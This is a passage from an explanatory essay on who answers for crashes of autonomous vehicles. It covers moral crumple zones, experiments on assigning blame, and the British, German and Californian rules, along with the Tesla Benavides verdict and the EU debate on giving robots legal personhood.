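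Closing responsibility gaps may also depend on power as much as on philosophy. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that it means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. In the first version of the crash, it is fairly easy to say who should answer for it, but the labourer could find it much harder to get the engineer's report.

### The moral crumple zone

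A company may instead let the remote worker take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that she had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish argues that this shift of blame can happen by accident as well as by design.

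Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

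The operators made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish argues that blaming only the operators leaves out the people who designed the control room and set the conditions in which the operators worked.

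A similar question arose in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, which gave the public an obvious person to blame. But people find it very hard to watch a machine that rarely fails, as Bainbridge explained decades earlier, and Uber had designed a job that required them to do so. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) argue in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* that road users who have no fair opportunity to meet their obligations are less blameworthy for an accident.

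Some operators are still at fault. A safety driver who watches a film has decided not to do her job, while one whose attention drifts after an hour of empty road has reached an ordinary human limit. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same training, information and time would probably have prevented the accident. If not, punishing the operator will do little to prevent another accident, because her replacement will face the same task.

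Crumple zones are a particular risk with machines that people call autonomous but still supervise. The manufacturer can take credit for the machine's independence while everything goes well, and point to the supervisor when something goes wrong. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in 2016 and killed the man inside the car, Tesla said that its customer is "always in control and responsible", according to Nyholm. By contrast, after a minor collision between one of its cars and a bus that year, Google said that it clearly bore some responsibility.

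### Whom do people blame?

Experiments suggest that people give machines more of the blame when the machines seem more autonomous. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, had people work with a robot in a laboratory. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and themselves and their co-workers less. When the robot explained its behaviour, they blamed their co-workers less but did not blame the robot less. *Who Is to Blame?* describes a similar result from Serenko, whose participants held a virtual agent more responsible when it appeared to have more autonomy than usual.

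If people react to taxis in the same way, a company could benefit from calling its cars autonomous, because after a crash people would direct some of their anger at a machine that cannot pay damages or change its own policy. The experiments measure how people assign blame, not who deserves it, which is the subject of the responsibility-gap argument.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues tested a situation closer to Elish's. They described crashes in which two drivers, such as a person and a machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person.

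This result fits Elish's concern, although the participants were judging hypothetical crashes in which the human driver really had made a mistake. It also suggests how people might judge the crash at the roadworks. Both the remote worker and the car made a mistake, and a short news report could describe her wrong answer in one sentence. Readers would learn about the head of operations only if somebody asked why the taxi was allowed into roadworks.

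## How does the law decide who is driving?

Lawmakers in Britain, Germany and California ask who controls a car's movements and whether anybody has to watch it, rather than whether the car governs itself. They then make a company or a person answerable for what the car does. If a driverless taxi runs a red light, who has to deal with the consequences varies a good deal among the three places.

### Control and monitoring

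The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) contains a short definition. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if it meets two conditions:

1. The vehicle's equipment controls its motion, and no individual does.
2. No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

A Level 2 car fails the second condition because its driver has to watch the road, even if her hands are in her lap. A taxi that an employee steers remotely fails the first. A Waymo taxi would probably meet both, since the company's remote assistants answer requests and do not watch each trip. The delivery robots in Seoul show how much the second condition depends on staffing. At first, one operator watched two or three robots continuously, presumably to step in if needed. By the British test, those robots weren't travelling autonomously, but they might have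 been once the operator stopped watching, without any change to their software.

The definition requires independence from people but allows a car to depend on other machines. A vehicle's "equipment" includes electronic equipment outside it that interacts with the equipment inside, so a car could rely on a company's distant servers and still travel autonomously. SAE International would call that car cooperative if it needed the servers for important functions. In the terms of Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, British law treats the car as autonomous about its own motion with respect to human individuals.

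Before the government can authorise a car, the car must also be able to travel autonomously to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government has to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. The assessment applies to particular places and circumstances, so the same car could pass for city streets and fail for a motorway in fog.

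Germany and California use similar tests. German law requires a car with an "autonomous driving function" to drive itself in its approved area without manual intervention or constant monitoring. California's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a human operator's active physical control or monitoring. A car can pass these tests without choosing its own goals.

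### Who answers for what in Britain?

The British act divides a driver's responsibilities among three roles.

| Role | Who has it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company that the vehicle's authorisation names | Keeping the vehicle safe and legal enough to drive itself, and its traffic infractions |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control but is not controlling it | A driver's other duties, but not the way the vehicle drives itself |
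| No-user-in-charge operator | A licensed company that oversees journeys without such a person | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |

Suppose a man is reading a newspaper while his authorised car drives itself along a motorway. If the car breaks the speed limit, he has committed no offence. He can still commit an offence by being drunk, because his immunity covers only how the car drives and the law otherwise treats him as the driver.

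If the car needs the user to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" that gives him enough time to prepare, and it must keep driving safely and legally during that time. His immunity normally ends when the time runs out. But the car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it fails to do so, the user isn't guilty of an offence that results.

The user-in-charge also has some protection after he takes control. If the car has already steered into a dangerous position, he isn't guilty of the resulting offence unless his own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This should make it harder to use him as a moral crumple zone. It won't help everyone, though, because a defendant has to prove in court that he was the user-in-charge at the time.

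A passenger in a driverless taxi who cannot take control is not a user-in-charge, so she has none of these duties. The licensed operator oversees her journey. It is a new offence to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless the car has an authorised driverless feature switched on and a licensed operator oversees the trip. A person who knowingly sent an unauthorised car home empty would be guilty even if it drove perfectly. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

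The UK Parliament also gave ministers the power to make companies nominate an individual responsible for the information they provide. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* notes that certain senior decision-makers can commit a crime by misleading the regulator. These rules could apply to someone like the head of operations in the imagined crash at the roadworks if the company had hidden the engineer's report from the regulator.

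Nearly all of this had yet to take effect in June 2026. Two smaller changes had applied since January. They extended two existing offences, tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts, to cover software. The government has said it plans to implement the whole act in the second half of 2027.

### Germany's human supervisor

Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in 2021 to let driverless vehicles move from tests to regular service in approved areas. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, describes the *technical supervisor*, a role the law created. The supervisor must be a human being, not a company, and must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres from outside, but doesn't have to watch it constantly.

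For example, a driverless minibus might meet a broken-down lorry that it can pass only by crossing a solid white line. German law doesn't allow it to break traffic rules on its own initiative. It has to stop in the safest place it can with its hazard lights on, suggest a way round, and send the supervisor enough data to judge the situation. If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the minibus must not carry it out. Waymo's cars also check their assistants' suggestions before following them, but German law requires this check.

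Germany probably requires the supervisor partly because of an older treaty. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and in 2021 the German government argued that a person who could deactivate the vehicle from a distance was enough to satisfy international rules. Countries have since agreed on an amendment for automated vehicles, so Germany may eventually be able to stop requiring a supervisor.

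German law protects the supervisor from liability better than it protects an ordinary driver. After a crash, a court presumes that a driver was at fault unless he proves otherwise, but the supervisor is liable only if somebody shows that she breached her duties negligently or intentionally.

The vehicle's *keeper*, normally the company that runs it, is liable for damage the vehicle causes, even if no one was at fault. The only exception is force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. A software failure generally doesn't count. The keeper must also maintain the vehicle and check it every day before it sets off. Parliament doubled the limit on no-fault liability to 10 million euros for injuries caused by automated driving.

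An injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, insurers often fail to recover it because software faults are hard to prove and their access to the vehicle's data is limited. The victim is compensated sooner, but the company at fault may never pay.

Nobody has tested these rules much in practice. Germany's vehicle authority reported on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in the country yet had a Level 4 operating permit, though several cities were running trials. Researchers and companies blame this mainly on the lack of common international rules, which makes it hard to sell enough vehicles.

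A person using a Level 3 car in Germany is still legally its driver. They may turn their attention away from the road, but they must take over immediately when the car prompts them to, or when they ought to notice that they need to. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and low demand.

### How do police cite a car with no driver?

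In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car and had nobody to give a ticket to. They had to contact the company instead, as Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* reports. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

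1. An officer observes an apparent traffic violation and may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company.
3. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.
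4. The DMV investigates and decides what the manufacturer has to put right.

A manufacturer can lose its permit if it misses the deadline or cannot fix the problem, according to a DMV statement in The Washington Times (2026). But the bill that created the notices does not set a penalty for the violation itself. A human driver would normally have to pay a fine, so the bill does not quite treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", as its author, Phil Ting, said it would.

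California Assembly Democrats (2024) expected the notices to give the DMV data for tracking the cars' safety and adjusting permits when necessary. A fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to a company with thousands of taxis, but an order like the one that barred Waymo's taxis from California's freeways affects the company's whole fleet in the state. The system's weakness is that a notice, unlike a ticket, doesn't automatically bring a fine and may lead to nothing unless the DMV decides to act.

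The rules differ between states because the federal government regulates the safety of vehicles, including through NHTSA's recalls, while states regulate drivers and traffic. Congress has been working on a national law for driverless cars since 2017, when the House passed a bill that the Senate never passed. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

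### A driverless taxi runs a red light

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger in the back runs a red light. A police officer sees it, and nobody is hurt.

In Britain, when the act is fully in force, the taxi itself "commits a traffic infraction", because a person who drove that way would have committed an offence. The company named in the authorisation is responsible for the infraction. The government can order the company to prevent similar infractions, make it pay a penalty, or suspend the authorisation. It can also order the company to provide redress if the taxi caused other road users "inconvenience or annoyance", for example by blocking the junction.

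If a driverless car runs a red light in Germany, there is no driver to fine, and the supervisor does not become one by being on duty. German law requires the vehicle to be technically able to obey traffic lights, and the manufacturer has to declare that it can. Running the light is therefore mainly evidence that the vehicle may not meet the conditions of its permit. In California, a police officer issues a notice to the manufacturer.

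| | Britain, once the act is in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the passenger answerable? | No | No | No |
| Who answers for the red light? | The authorised company | The manufacturer, for the vehicle's abilities; the supervisor, only for her own negligence | The manufacturer |
| What can happen to them? | An order, a penalty or loss of the authorisation | Trouble over the vehicle's permit; a claim for damages if someone is hurt | An investigation, then limits on the permit or its loss |
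| Who pays an injured cyclist first? | The insurer | The keeper's insurer | Whoever she successfully sues, or their insurer |

The last row matters most to a cyclist hit by the taxi. In Britain she doesn't have to prove fault. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates her and may then try to recover the money from the authorised company, as Slaughter and May explain. In Germany, the keeper's liability protects her in much the same way. In California she would normally rely on ordinary negligence and product defect law, so she might have to show what went wrong in the software.

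Now suppose the taxi stopped at the light and contacted a remote worker because the signal seemed stuck, and the worker wrongly told it to go. In Britain the authorised company can avoid a penalty only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to follow its licence rules. This would be hard to prove if the taxi could detect the red light, and one company might hold both roles anyway. In Germany the supervisor could be personally liable if she was careless, although the keeper would still owe the cyclist compensation. California's notice would go to the manufacturer, as before.

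Germany goes furthest in giving an individual employee, the supervisor, a legal role in the trip. The supervisor has a duty to respond when the vehicle needs help, but is also the easiest person to criticise afterwards. Britain concentrates on companies, which can change the software. That seems better suited to most failures of a driverless taxi, as long as the regulator has enough information to tell what the company knew.

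### What did the Benavides verdict decide?

The law is harder to apply when a car does much of the driving but still needs a driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

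In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, as 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. The jury assigned the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

McGee was legally the driver. Autopilot was a Level 2 system that he had to supervise, so under British law the car wouldn't have been travelling "autonomously" and he would have had no immunity. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the system's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

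The jury evidently thought that both had contributed, and it assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. Its verdict shows that a manufacturer can share liability for a crash even when the law and the manual make a person responsible for watching the road. This is reasonable, because a company that sells a system for people to supervise can expect some of them to stop paying attention. But the verdict doesn't make a supervised car self-driving, and one jury's decision about one crash doesn't establish that Autopilot is defective in general.

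Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. A Florida senator proposed a bill to restrict the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

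### Could the robot itself be liable?

In a February 2017 resolution on civil law and robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". Such a robot would itself be responsible for making good any damage it caused. The resolution was not binding, and electronic personhood was one of several options it listed, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

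A legal person doesn't have to be human or have a mind. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. Supporters of electronic personhood could therefore say they were proposing a legal device, not claiming that robots are conscious. If a delivery robot had its own registration number and insured fund, a pedestrian whose wrist it broke could claim from that fund without first finding out whether the manufacturer, programmer or owner had made a mistake.

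The resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out independently of outside control, and described this as "purely technological". But it also argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less people can regard them as simple tools of somebody else. This argument is weak for the same reason as the argument for a responsibility gap, because the company that sends a robot out still chooses its purpose.

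In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal to give robots legal personhood. They thought it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and was too influenced by science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Treating robots like human beings would imply giving them human rights, while a company has people who represent and direct it. In *Robot as Legal Person*, Avila Negri adds that supporters who use companies as a model overlook the problems that companies' separate legal personality already causes.

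Giving a robot separate legal personality can protect the people behind it from paying for the harm it causes. If a robot had a fund of 50,000 euros and caused injuries worth 800,000, its victim could be left 750,000 euros short unless she could also claim from the company behind it. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring more insurance or by keeping the company liable as well. But then the insurer or the company would cover the loss, and the robot's personhood would add little. British and German law already let a victim claim from an insurer without making the car a person.

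The Commission did not take up the suggestion. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that giving machines legal personality was unnecessary, because people or existing legal persons could be held responsible for the harm. The European Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI systems in a resolution in October 2020.

The European Union revised its rules on defective products instead. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product and makes it easier for victims to prove a defect when a system is too complex for them to examine. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. A person injured by a robot's faulty software will then be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer, which, unlike the robot, can pay and can correct the fault.
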